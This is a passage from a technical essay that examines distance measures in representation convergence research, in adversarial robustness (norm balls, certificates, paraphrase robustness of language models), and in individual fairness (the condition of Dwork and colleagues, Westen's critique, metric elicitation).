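A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, for example, becomes 0.10/0.70, or 0.14. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 items as Huh and colleagues. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no agreement after calibration. They therefore propose a weaker claim, named after Aristotle, that networks become more similar in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart the items are. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation, since networks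 with the same distances between all items would also have the same neighbours.

### More items

The overlap between two networks' nearest-neighbour lists depends on how many items are being compared. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a red sports car may include other cars in both networks simply because nothing closer is available. Among millions, a vision model's nearest neighbours may be cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model's may be cars whose captions mention the same make, so the lists no longer match even though both are reasonable.

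Koepke and colleagues tested this with DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model. The two models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but only 0.8% among 15 million. The overlap in the larger set is still far above chance, which would be less than 0.0001%.

The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at about 1% of the collection as the collection grew. The original result used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, which is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues conclude that it measured agreement about broad categories. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so adding items doesn't by itself make the score collapse.

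They also checked whether the trend continued in newer language models. Across 55 models, it partly continued when they measured capability by how well the models predicted ordinary text, but levelled off when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' overlap worse than guessing the newer models' average did. This comparison kept the vision model fixed, so it doesn't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

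A defender of the hypothesis can argue that we should expect imperfect agreement because captions omit most of what is in a picture. Koepke and colleagues, who report that Huh and colleagues anticipated this limit, tested how much it matters by generating captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions brought the models closer, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that point, CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of its value between two vision models, while the equivalent figure for RSA was only 51–58%. CKA mostly reflects the few directions in which items differ most, whereas RSA compares the order of all the distances, so the same pair of models can look much more aligned under CKA than under RSA.

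### Which items are near, and how near

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that comparing neighbour overlap with CKA mixes up two questions. Neighbour overlap is local and considers only which items are related, while CKA is global and also considers the size of the distances. To separate the two questions, the paper adds a global measure that ignores the size of the distances: the share of links that the two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length.

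After calibration, tree overlap generally rose with capability, as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then required the lengths of shared links to match as well. They gave each shared link the weight

w = e^(−|ln d_X − ln d_Y| / τ),

where d_X and d_Y are its rescaled lengths in the two networks, and τ here sets how much mismatch to tolerate. For lengths that differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1 and 0.39 when τ is 0.1. When τ is 0.01, it is less than 0.0001. At that strictest of the three settings, the average score was only about 6% of its original value for both neighbours and trees. Some fall was inevitable, because a stricter requirement can only lower the weights. The better evidence is that the upward trend with capability also flattened. On this account, networks converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

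In October, Shi and colleagues disputed the global part of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In their experiments, these links made up about 88% of the links shared by the trees of vision and language models, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as nearest-neighbour overlap. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but the experiments did not establish a trend with model size.

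Their paper also contains the best reply so far on behalf of the Platonic hypothesis, although they don't claim it is true. They argue that null calibration can itself remove a real trend. For CKA, the threshold depends mostly on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the best-matching pair. Suppose a larger model raises the best raw score from 0.40 to 0.50, while one high-dimensional layer raises the threshold from 0.30 to 0.45. The calibrated score falls from 0.14 to 0.09, even though the best match may have improved.

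In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of each network, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four model families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

This reply weakens the case against global convergence more than it supports convergence. The comparison includes only three sizes of LLaMA-1, and calibrating each pair of layers before picking the best reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to what Shi and colleagues had predicted. The results at a fixed layer also depend on how the researcher prepares the embeddings, a step few readers would notice. For the BLOOMZ models, the trend in CKA at the middle layer was 0.70 with extreme values clipped first, as Huh and colleagues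 had done, and −1.00 with the embeddings only scaled to length 1. The trend in neighbour overlap, the most robust finding in this debate, also changed sign, from 0.84 to −0.92.

Shi and colleagues also reply to Koepke and colleagues that, with k fixed, adding items makes each neighbourhood smaller. The test therefore becomes stricter, and the fall in overlap comes at least partly from this change of scale. This is a fair objection to comparing 0.135 with 0.008, but it doesn't show that the models agree on fine detail.

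The vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied order many pairs of items differently by distance, so the distances in one network are not simply a stretched version of those in the other, as with A and C in the four-item example. After fitting a straight line between the squared distances of two networks, they found that allowing any increasing curve explained only about another 0.1% of the mismatch. At present, a designer who took a distance from what capable networks agree on would get broad groups of related things, but would still have to choose how to compare the members of a group.

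### Choosing what to compare

All of these measures start from a set of items chosen beforehand. Khaous and Wisniewski tested how much this choice matters using vowels, whose correct arrangement they knew in advance. Vowels have two main resonances, which depend on the height and position of the tongue. Plotting one resonance against the other gives a map of a language's vowels, which anyone can measure from recordings without using the networks under test.

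They compared this map with 27 representations of speech in 15 languages to see how much better trained speech and audio models did than standard sound features, which involve no learning. RSA gave a typical score of 0.90 for the trained models, 0.85 for the standard features, and 0.50 for untrained networks.

To compare how well two representations distinguish vowels, a researcher has to decide which vowels to include and which to treat as the same, and phoneticians disagree about both. The English recordings had 28 vowel categories. Khaous and Wisniewski repeatedly drew random sets of five and measured the gap between the trained models and the standard features. The gaps from two sets differed by 0.146 on average, while the gap they were trying to measure was 0.0545. Two researchers who chose different sets could therefore easily disagree about which representation was better. The number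 of categories had almost no effect on the average gap, which changed by only 0.005 between five categories and 28.

Random sets of five exaggerate the problem somewhat, because researchers would not choose vowels at random. Restricting the draws to sets about as spread out as the vowels of real languages removed a fifth of the variation, but the rest was still about twice the gap. Larger sets also gave more consistent rankings. The rankings of the 27 representations from two random sets of 14 English vowels had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for sets of five. Small sets are unavoidable for Spanish, Mandarin and Polish, which have only about five vowel categories. The result for random sets comes from English alone, the only language in the study with enough categories to test it, and the sizes may differ for other kinds of item.

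Grouping categories can also favour weaker representations. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03. By contrast, switching from RSA to CKA or Procrustes distance left the trained models ahead by a similar margin, once each metric was rescaled to run from an untrained network's score to that of a perfect match.

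Khaous and Wisniewski recommend that researchers list every category they compared, because a summary of the set would not reveal the problem. Four statistics describing how well a set of vowels covers the map explained only about 10% of the variation in the gap.

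## When a change to an input counts as small

An image classifier should give a photograph of a horse the same label after a change that doesn't matter, but classifiers often fail to do this. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, the change is too faint for people to notice.

Deciding whether a model has mislabelled an altered image requires knowing the image's correct label. Researchers define this as the label given by a labelling oracle, an idealised judge that labels every input correctly and usually stands for human consensus. If f(x) is the model's answer and O(x) is the oracle's, the model is wrong wherever f(x) ≠ O(x). Because people can't label every possible image, most research measures the distance between the original and altered images, and assumes that any change below a certain size leaves the correct label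 unchanged.

### Norm balls and certificates

A norm ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x, as measured by a norm. The L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value, so a radius of 8/255 lets every colour value in an image change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Adversarial training, the most successful defence, repeatedly finds the change within the ball that most increases the model's error and trains the model to give the changed input its original label.

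A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within the ball alters the model's answer. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the radius of the ball, the total changes by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the total is 3 and that sum is 5, changes within a radius of 0.4 move the total by at most 2, so the answer stays "cat". Changes within a radius of 0.7 could move it by 3.5, so there is no certificate at that radius.

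Deep networks need more elaborate proofs, but the guarantee has the same form. A certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4 means that, for at least 87% of test images, the model labels the image correctly and gives the same label to everything in the ball around it. No proof about the model can establish whether that label is correct throughout the ball. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a useless classifier that is perfectly robust because it returns the same answer for every input.

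### Why no radius is right

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a model can fail on a changed input. The model can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the correct label stays the same, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the correct label changes.

They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. In symbols, whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x),

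d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂).

If a distance isn't aligned, some input x is closer to an input x₂ with a different label than to an input x₁ with the same label. Suppose images lie on a line, where everything from −4 up to 1 is a "3" and everything from 1 onwards is a "5". The image at 0 is a "3", but it is 1 away from the nearest "5" and 3 away from the "3" at −3.

- With a radius of 0.5, robustness around 0 places no requirement on the image at −3, so the model may mislabel it and be too sensitive.
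- With a radius of 2, the model has to answer "3" for everything from −2 to 2, including the images from 1 to 2 that are really "5", so it is too invariant.

Choosing a separate radius for each image doesn't help, because any radius below 1 has the same problem as 0.5, and any radius of 1 or more has the same problem as 2.

The argument proves that robustness within a norm ball, whatever its radius, can't rule out both kinds of failure, but not that every model must fail. A model trained with a small radius may still label the image at −3 correctly, perhaps because it has seen similar ones, and a classifier that always agreed with the oracle would avoid both kinds of failure under any distance.

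The Euclidean distance between two photographs can be a poor measure of how different they look. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and added invisible random noise of the same Euclidean size to another copy. A classifier whose output stays the same under every change of that size would also label the pineapple a goldfinch.

### An aligned distance would solve the task

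An aligned distance would remedy this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle, because either can be used to build the other.

1. **From a distance to a classifier.** Store one labelled example of each class, which for digits means ten images. To classify a new image, find the closest stored example and copy its label. If the new image is a "3", alignment guarantees that the stored "3" is closer than the other nine. This nearest-neighbour classifier therefore never makes a mistake.
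2. **From a classifier to a distance.** Given a perfect classifier f, let d(x, x′) = 0 if f(x) = f(x′), and 1 otherwise. Inputs with the same label are then always closer than inputs with different labels, so the distance is aligned.

*Distance Functions are Hard* warned about this kind of wrong-way reduction. It can happen even when the distance we want isn't value-laden, as in classifying digits, where people rarely disagree about which ones are 3s.

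### Would a weaker definition escape?

The definition of alignment is strict. It requires a thick, slanted 3 to be closer to a thin, upright 3 than to any image of another digit, even one made by altering a single stroke of the thick 3. A useful distance might not need to meet this requirement, so the lemma would matter less if it didn't apply to a weaker one.

One option is to let the distance make occasional errors. Suppose it makes the right comparison in 99% of randomly chosen cases. The ten-image classifier needs nine correct comparisons for each new image, so on average it errs on at most 9% of images. An approximately aligned distance therefore gives an approximately correct classifier. Such classifiers already exist, but their low average error gives little protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has picked because the classifier gets them wrong.

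Another option is to compare only nearby images. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, divide the images in a norm ball into those that keep the original's label and those that change it. A distance could be required to separate these two groups exactly, without ranking distant 3s. But this still comes close to solving the task. If a chain of small steps, each of them a 3, connects any 3 to any other, then one labelled 3 and a correct test at each step are enough to identify them all. Chains of merely similar things drift, but having the same label is transitive, so an exact test doesn't. (Finding the chain could still take a very long search.)

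The difficulty in the lemma comes from wanting a distance that accepts every harmless change and rejects every harmful one. A one-sided requirement avoids this difficulty. Every change below the threshold must keep the label, but changes above it may or may not. Any norm with a small enough radius meets this requirement for an image that isn't on the border between two classes. Turning such a distance into a classifier would take a stored example near every possible image. The drawback is that a small radius excludes many harmless changes, such as moving a digit a few pixels to the left.

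### The certified digit classifier

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the radii in use were small enough to meet even the one-sided requirement. They used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which classifiers had become robust to large changes. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Within a radius of 0.4, black can become 0.4 and white can become 0.6, which removes most of the contrast. Within a radius of 0.5, every image could become the same uniform grey, so no classifier could have certificates at that radius for images of two different digits.

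The researchers altered 100 test images automatically, and one of them altered another 50 by hand, keeping every change within the radius. Forty people labelled the results. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. At radius 0.4, the label changed for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the hand-altered ones. When the digits were unaltered, everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100.

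One classifier from earlier work had a certified accuracy of 87% at this radius. It agreed with people on 60% of the automatic images (63% in the paper's results section) and 12% of the hand-made ones, where guessing among ten digits would give 10%. The proof behind the certificate is correct, and the classifier kept the original label for 96% of the automatic images. It disagreed with people because the original label was often no longer right.

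These percentages mostly reflect how often the alterations changed the digit. If people see a new digit in 88% of images, any classifier that keeps the original labels will agree with them on about 12%. The hand-made images show that the ball contains many images for which the certified answer is wrong, but they are deliberate worst cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often such changes would arise by accident.

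Robust classifiers also did worse than an ordinary one. On the automatically generated images that people labelled differently after a change of radius 0.4, an ordinary classifier gave the new label 51% of the time, while one designed to resist such changes gave it only 8% of the time. The samples are small (37 images in this case), but the pattern was the same at radius 0.3 and in a test that limited how many pixels could change. Even training with a radius below 0.1 made classifiers more likely to miss a changed digit, so choosing a small radius doesn't fully avoid the problem.

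Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in a tidy dataset but don't determine it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes to the image barely affect that number. In their simplified model, the true label is the sign of a number a, which is 0.5 or −0.5. Another number, b, is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as a in the training data. A classifier that uses only b scores almost perfectly, and no change smaller than 1 alters its output, even though changing a by just over 0.5 can reverse the true label.

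### The case for norm balls

Robustness within a norm ball remains useful as a minimal requirement. Anyone can check whether a change lies within the radius by subtracting one image from the other, without asking people what they see. A model that changes its answer within a very small ball has clearly made a mistake, but passing the test doesn't show that it handles other changes well. Jacobsen and colleagues criticise reliance on norm balls but still call robustness to them a useful benchmark. Addepalli and colleagues accept that a perceptually aligned distance is as hard to find as a perfect classifier, and treat this as a reason to keep working with norms.

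The defence is strongest for small radii. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Addepalli and colleagues regard a radius of 8/255 as imperceptible and 32/255 as too large to be useful in practice. At 16/255, some altered images look unchanged, but an altered image of a frog may begin to look like a deer. Ordinary adversarial training still trains the model to label that image "frog". When the training radius rose from 8/255 to 16/255, one standard method's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81% to 65%.

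Perceptual distances such as LPIPS, which compares the activations of a trained network, are one alternative. Addepalli and colleagues used LPIPS to find altered images that should keep their label. But the usual AlexNet-based version failed to separate label-keeping changes from label-changing ones. LPIPS worked only when they replaced AlexNet with an adversarially trained network. The better distance therefore depended on a classifier that was already fairly robust, much as one would expect from the lemma.

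A designer can also list the transformations that shouldn't matter, such as small rotations and shifts. This avoids putting every possible change on one scale, and people can check each item. But each transformation needs a limit. Rotating a 6 by 20° leaves it readable, but doing so nine times turns it into a 9. The list also covers only what its author thought of. When Tramèr and colleagues added rotations and shifts to the training of digit classifiers, the classifiers agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

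### Where image robustness stands

CIFAR-10 remains a standard test of robustness within a norm ball. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported what was then the best result at radius 8/255, though later work may have improved on it. Their classifier was correct on 93.7% of unaltered images and 73.7% of attacked ones. They projected that matching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

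Part of the remaining gap comes from the test. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the classifier got wrong, and by their judgments 727 no longer fit their original label. Leaving those out raises the classifier's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the full attacked set, and they expect classifiers to level off there too.

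The study is small, and the raters weren't independent of the research. Still, 727 is about 7% of the 10,000 test images, so even a radius that researchers had treated as imperceptible seems to break the one-sided requirement for some images, at least when the attack targets a robust classifier.

### Rewording a question

Text has no obvious equivalent of a norm ball. Deleting one word, such as "not", can reverse the correct answer, while rewording the whole text may leave it unchanged. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a change as meaning-preserving if it keeps the expected answer and removes nothing needed to find it. This replaces the distance with a judgment about the correct label, which is practical because the researchers have to judge only the changes they make, not every text within some radius.

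They applied such changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in accuracy from each type. The most damaging kind of paraphrase lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by only 0.4 percentage points on average, but lowered that of GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, by 5.7 points. Typos, altered spacing and similar word-level changes lowered their accuracy by 6.5 and 9.3 points, respectively. Reasoning may not protect against typos. In a test with 100 items, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that keyboard typos lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode by 14.7 points, the largest drop among the leading models it tested.

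Average accuracy can hide many changed answers, because a model may start getting some questions wrong and others right. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions. They kept a paraphrase only if it and the original entailed each other and a language model judged that both asked for the same information. They used deterministic decoding so that random sampling couldn't explain different answers. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study.

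| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Original and majority verdicts differ | Wordings get conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

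On SimpleQA, accuracy moved by less than one point, yet nearly 30% of questions received conflicting grades, such as correct and incorrect. Across all the models, the last two columns reached 23% and 47%.

Some of these conflicts may come from faulty paraphrases that changed the question's meaning. Human annotators confirmed 92–98% of the paraphrases they checked, depending on the benchmark. If 5% were faulty and each question had five paraphrases, about 23% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. The disagreement between the original and majority verdicts is harder to explain this way, since one bad paraphrase will rarely change a majority.

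A model looks less robust when it is tested by searching for a wording that makes it fail than by averaging over wordings. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning but cause errors. Larger models usually made fewer mistakes on any single paraphrase, but for many questions that models had answered correctly, at least one of five paraphrases still caused an error.

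Reasoning helps models answer consistently under some rewordings. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described the order of a row of people, then rewrote statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" as "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to 79.2% of the paired questions without reasoning and 99.4% with high reasoning effort. These rows had up to 1,024 people. In a separate test with 2,048 people, which also presented the questions differently, only 67% of the answers matched at high effort.

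The type of rewording matters too. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote five related versions of each of 350 logic questions. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 86.6%. If its errors had been independent and equally common in every version, the second figure would have been about 95%. Changing to the passive voice caused few errors, but double negation and contrapositives caused more. The contrapositive of "if it is raining, the ground is wet" is "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". These rewordings are logically equivalent to the original but may take more work to answer, so not every error shows that the model was misled by wording alone.

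One of the five versions was meant to reverse the answer, for example by changing "Is the ground wet?" to "Is the ground not wet?" GPT-5.4 answered both the original and the reversed question correctly in 98.6% of cases. A test made only of rewordings that keep the answer would not detect a model that ignored the word "not", just as a certificate does not detect that a digit has changed. It would also rate a model that always said "yes" as perfectly consistent. In the ordering task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers to 57.3% of the pairs, but both answers were correct in only 33.2%.

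## When two people count as like cases

A lender deciding whether two applicants deserve the same answer has no correct label to consult, whereas researchers who doubt a digit classifier's answer can ask people what the digit is. The traditional principle, usually traced to Aristotle, is to treat like cases alike. Computer scientists have turned it into an inequality between two distances, one between people and one between the ways an institution treats them. Someone still has to decide how to measure the distance between people, and legal scholars were already arguing in the 1980s about the principle's lack of a standard for which people are alike.

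### Is the principle empty?

Westen, an American law professor, argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of treating like cases alike has no content of its own. If "alike" meant alike in every respect, the principle would apply to nobody, because no two people are. If it meant alike in some respect, everybody would have to receive the same treatment, because any two people have something in common. (Goodman's argument against similarity in general starts the same way.) "Alike" must therefore mean alike according to some moral or legal rule, and such a rule already settles the treatment. If people over 65 travel free, two 70-year-olds travel free because of that rule, and calling them alike adds nothing. Westen concluded that lawyers should stop appealing to equality.

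Burton (1982), in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, replies that rules have the same weakness. The US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but these words don't settle whether hanging a governor in effigy counts as speech. A court has to decide whether the act is more like criticising the governor in public or a killing. Applying a rule therefore also requires judging likeness, so lawyers who gave up equality for this reason would have to give up rules too, which they can hardly do.

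According to *In Defense of Equality*, another reply, Westen shows only that equality is insufficient by itself, and people still need the principle because they learn from it that different treatment matters. Peters agrees with Westen that the traditional wording is a tautology, but finds real content in a related principle, that the way one person was treated can be a reason to treat an equal in the same way. Suppose a judge gives probation to one of two equally guilty accomplices, and later decides that prison was the right sentence. If the judge considers only what the second accomplice deserves, the sentence should be prison, but equality gives the judge a reason for probation.

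Peters seems right that this adds something to the rule. But the judge must already have decided that the two people are equally guilty, and none of the replies offers a way to decide that.

### The Dwork condition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed the standard mathematical version of the principle, known as individual fairness. A decision system M gives each person x a probability for every possible outcome, written Mx. The system is fair if, for every two people x and y,

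D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d is the distance between the two people for the task at hand, and D is the distance between their chances of each outcome. For a loan that is either approved or denied, D can be the difference between their chances of approval.

Suppose a lender uses a test marked out of 100, and consider three applicants.

| Applicant | Score | Average at applicant's school | Score minus average |
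|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| Ben | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| Cal | 50 | 70 | −20 |

One possible distance is the difference in scores divided by 100. Another allows for schooling by using the last column instead.

| Pair | Distance on raw scores | Distance allowing for schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ana and Cal | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Cal | 0 | 0.3 |

If the lender approves Ana with probability 0.9, then under the distance based on raw scores, Ben's chance can be anything from 0.6 to 1, and Cal's must equal Ben's. Under the distance that adjusts for schooling, Ben's chance must be 0.9, and Cal's can be anything from 0.6 to 1. Chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 for Ana, Ben and Cal are therefore fair by the first distance and unfair by the second, while chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 are unfair by the first and fair by the second. To satisfy both distances, the lender would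 have to give all three applicants the same chance.

One philosophy behind affirmative action, as Dwork and colleagues describe it, supports such adjustments because raw measures may miss potential that unequal access to resources has left undeveloped. A lender could answer that repayment depends on what applicants can do now, whatever the cause. The two sides rank pairs of applicants differently by similarity, so moving a threshold can't settle their disagreement.

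The condition limits how far treatment may differ but never requires a difference, so a system that gives everybody the same chance always passes. Among the systems that pass, the lender can choose the one with the lowest expected loss, which Dwork and colleagues find by linear programming.

Because the condition limits differences in chances, it also rules out sharp cut-offs. If the lender approves everyone with 60 marks or more, applicants with 59 and 60 marks are 0.01 apart on raw scores, but their chances of approval differ by 1. The chance of approval would have to rise gradually, perhaps by one percentage point per mark, so many decisions would be made partly at random. But the condition avoids the trouble with thresholds on closeness, because it doesn't sort people into groups of "the same". A chain of similar applicants can lead from a likely approval to a likely refusal without any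 unfair step.

The choice of D also matters. If one person has a 1% chance of a rare benefit and another has a 0.1% chance, the difference is only 0.009, but the first person is ten times as likely to get it. Dwork and colleagues therefore also consider a measure based on the logarithm of the ratio, under which these two people are 2.3 apart.

The condition can also allow a group to be treated badly. In an example from the same paper, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members fall into a low-credit category, compared with 10% of everyone else. If the distance between the credit categories is large, an advertiser can use a hostile message to drive away everyone in the low-credit category, including most of the minority, without violating the condition. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues offer a variant that equalises outcomes between the groups and relaxes the condition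 for pairs from different groups.

### Asking a judge for the distance

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, obtains the distance between people from a trusted judge who knows the task and has no explicit biases. The judge answers two kinds of question, without having to explain the distance: whether person a is closer to b or to c, and what the numerical distance between two people is. Ilvento expects the comparisons to be much easier, so the method asks as few numerical questions as possible.

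It relies on the fact that underestimating a distance is safe. If the estimate is never larger than the true distance, any system that satisfies the estimate also satisfies the true distance. The triangle inequality provides such an estimate from a single reference person r:

|d(r, x) − d(r, y)| ≤ d(x, y).

If x is 0.5 from r and y is 0.2 from r, then x and y are at least 0.3 apart. The procedure has four steps:

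1. Sort all the applicants by their distance from r, using triplet questions.
2. Ask for the numerical distance from r to the first and last applicants in the list.
3. If the two numbers differ by more than a chosen tolerance α, split the list in half and repeat step 2 for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in the list the first number.
4. Estimate the distance between any two applicants by the difference between their numbers.

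The result never exceeds the true distance by more than α. For N applicants, sorting takes on the order of N log N triplet questions. Ilvento puts the number of numerical questions on the order of 1/α or log N, whichever is larger. That looks too low, because each sudden jump in the distances needs its own binary search, and there can be nearly 1/α jumps. For 1,000 applicants and a tolerance of 0.1, the judge would answer about 10,000 triplet questions and, at worst, roughly 120 numerical ones. That is far fewer than the 499,500 questions needed to cover every pair, but at ten seconds each, the triplet questions alone would take about 28 hours.

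Using a single reference person can also miss large differences. If x and y are both 0.4 from r, they may be anywhere from 0 to 0.8 apart, but the estimate is 0 and the lender has to treat them the same. Ilvento proposes repeating the procedure with several reference people and taking the largest estimate for each pair. Each estimate falls short of the pair's true distance by at most twice the distance from the reference person to the nearer of the two, so reference people who resemble many applicants work best.

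The main guarantees assume one judge, or several who always agree, whose answers never change. A relaxed version permits limited errors and answers of "too close to call". A majority vote among judges who disagree may not produce a usable judge. Suppose three judges rank a, b and c by closeness to r as a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. A majority puts a ahead of b, b ahead of c, and c ahead of a, so there is no order for step 1 to find.

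The people who judged everyday objects for THINGS often disagreed, and people judging loan applicants could too. A designer would have to measure how often the loan judges disagree.

### Learning from pairs and from records

*Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness* uses people's judgments about which pairs of individuals should be treated similarly, instead of a distance. An algorithm minimises its prediction errors while respecting those judgments, so the fairness is relative to the people who made them. Their answers need not be consistent with any metric, which makes disagreement among them less of an obstacle. The paper proves that both accuracy and fairness generalise beyond the training sample, and reports a preliminary study with COMPAS, a US dataset on criminal reoffending.

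Some researchers learn a distance from data, for instance by fitting the weights of a Mahalanobis distance to groups of people whom someone has marked as comparable. Dwork and colleagues suggest starting from measures that institutions already use, such as credit scores, and expect machine learning to help most with comparisons within one group.

Records of past decisions are a riskier source for a distance metric. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) describes a university that trains a system on old admissions decisions that favoured white applicants. The system predicts success accurately because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. A distance derived from these data would treat race as a relevant difference.

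Human judges can bring in the same bias. Fleisher points out that averaging over many judges removes random errors but not errors they share. If judges typically place people from different neighbourhoods 0.1 too far apart, the average of a thousand judgments will also be about 0.1 too high. Overestimates are the harmful errors in Ilvento's method because they permit unequal treatment that the true distance would forbid.

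### Comparing people across groups

Judgments of how similar two applicants are may be reliable when they share a background but unreliable when they don't. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Tsepenekas and Brugere (2022) therefore assume that the distance within each group is known, and ask experts only about pairs from different groups.

To compare a new applicant x from one group with y from another, the method finds the person most like x in a sample of x's group and the person most like y in a sample of y's group. It then uses the experts' distance between those two people as the distance between x and y. The error is at most the distance from x to the first person plus the distance from y to the second.

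The guarantee uses ε for accuracy and δ for the chance of failure. Each group needs a sample of (1/δ) ln(1/δ²) people. With δ = 0.05 that is about 120 people, so the experts have to compare about 14,400 pairs for two groups. For a random pair of new applicants, the chance that the estimate differs from the experts' distance by more than 6ε is then at most 10% plus the share of isolated people in each group. A person is isolated if a random member of the same group has less than a δ chance of being within ε of them.

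That exception can leave the guarantee covering no one. With ε = 0.01 and scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, only about 2% of a group lies within one mark of a typical applicant. This is below the 5% threshold, so everyone counts as isolated. The method might still work well, because the nearest of 120 sampled people would usually be less than a mark away, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. Tsepenekas and Brugere expect real groups to cluster around typical members, and report that their experiments support this. They also prove that no method can entirely avoid depending on isolated people.

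A second version asks experts about only a few representatives from each sample. When very few people are isolated, it needs at most about 400 expert answers on average instead of 14,400, which is close to the fewest any method could use. But its error bound rises from 6ε to 38ε, which for ε = 0.01 is 0.38, more than the distance between Ana and Ben on raw scores. Actual errors may be much smaller than this worst case.

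These guarantees cover random pairs of people, whereas individual fairness was meant to protect everyone. Someone with an unusual history is the most likely to have few similar people to be compared with, and so has the weakest protection.

### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher argues that individual fairness can't define fairness, because satisfying it isn't enough to make treatment fair, though it can help detect unfairness. A university that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, and so does a court system that raises everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. The people affected could still have a legitimate complaint.

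Fleisher's most important objection is that the distance already contains the moral judgment. Besides the university that learned to prefer white applicants, he describes one that adds points to Black applicants' test scores because the test may be biased and these applicants have less access to preparation. For the second university, a white applicant with 1400 points and a Black applicant with 1250 may be close together. A designer can build a distance that makes either university's system pass. Fleisher thinks the second university's use of race is much more defensible than the first's, but a designer has to make that judgment before choosing the distance.

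This is Westen's argument applied to software. Any decision system M, however unjust, satisfies the condition if d(x, y) is defined as D(Mx, My). The condition can therefore constrain a lender only if the distance is based on something other than the lender's own decisions.

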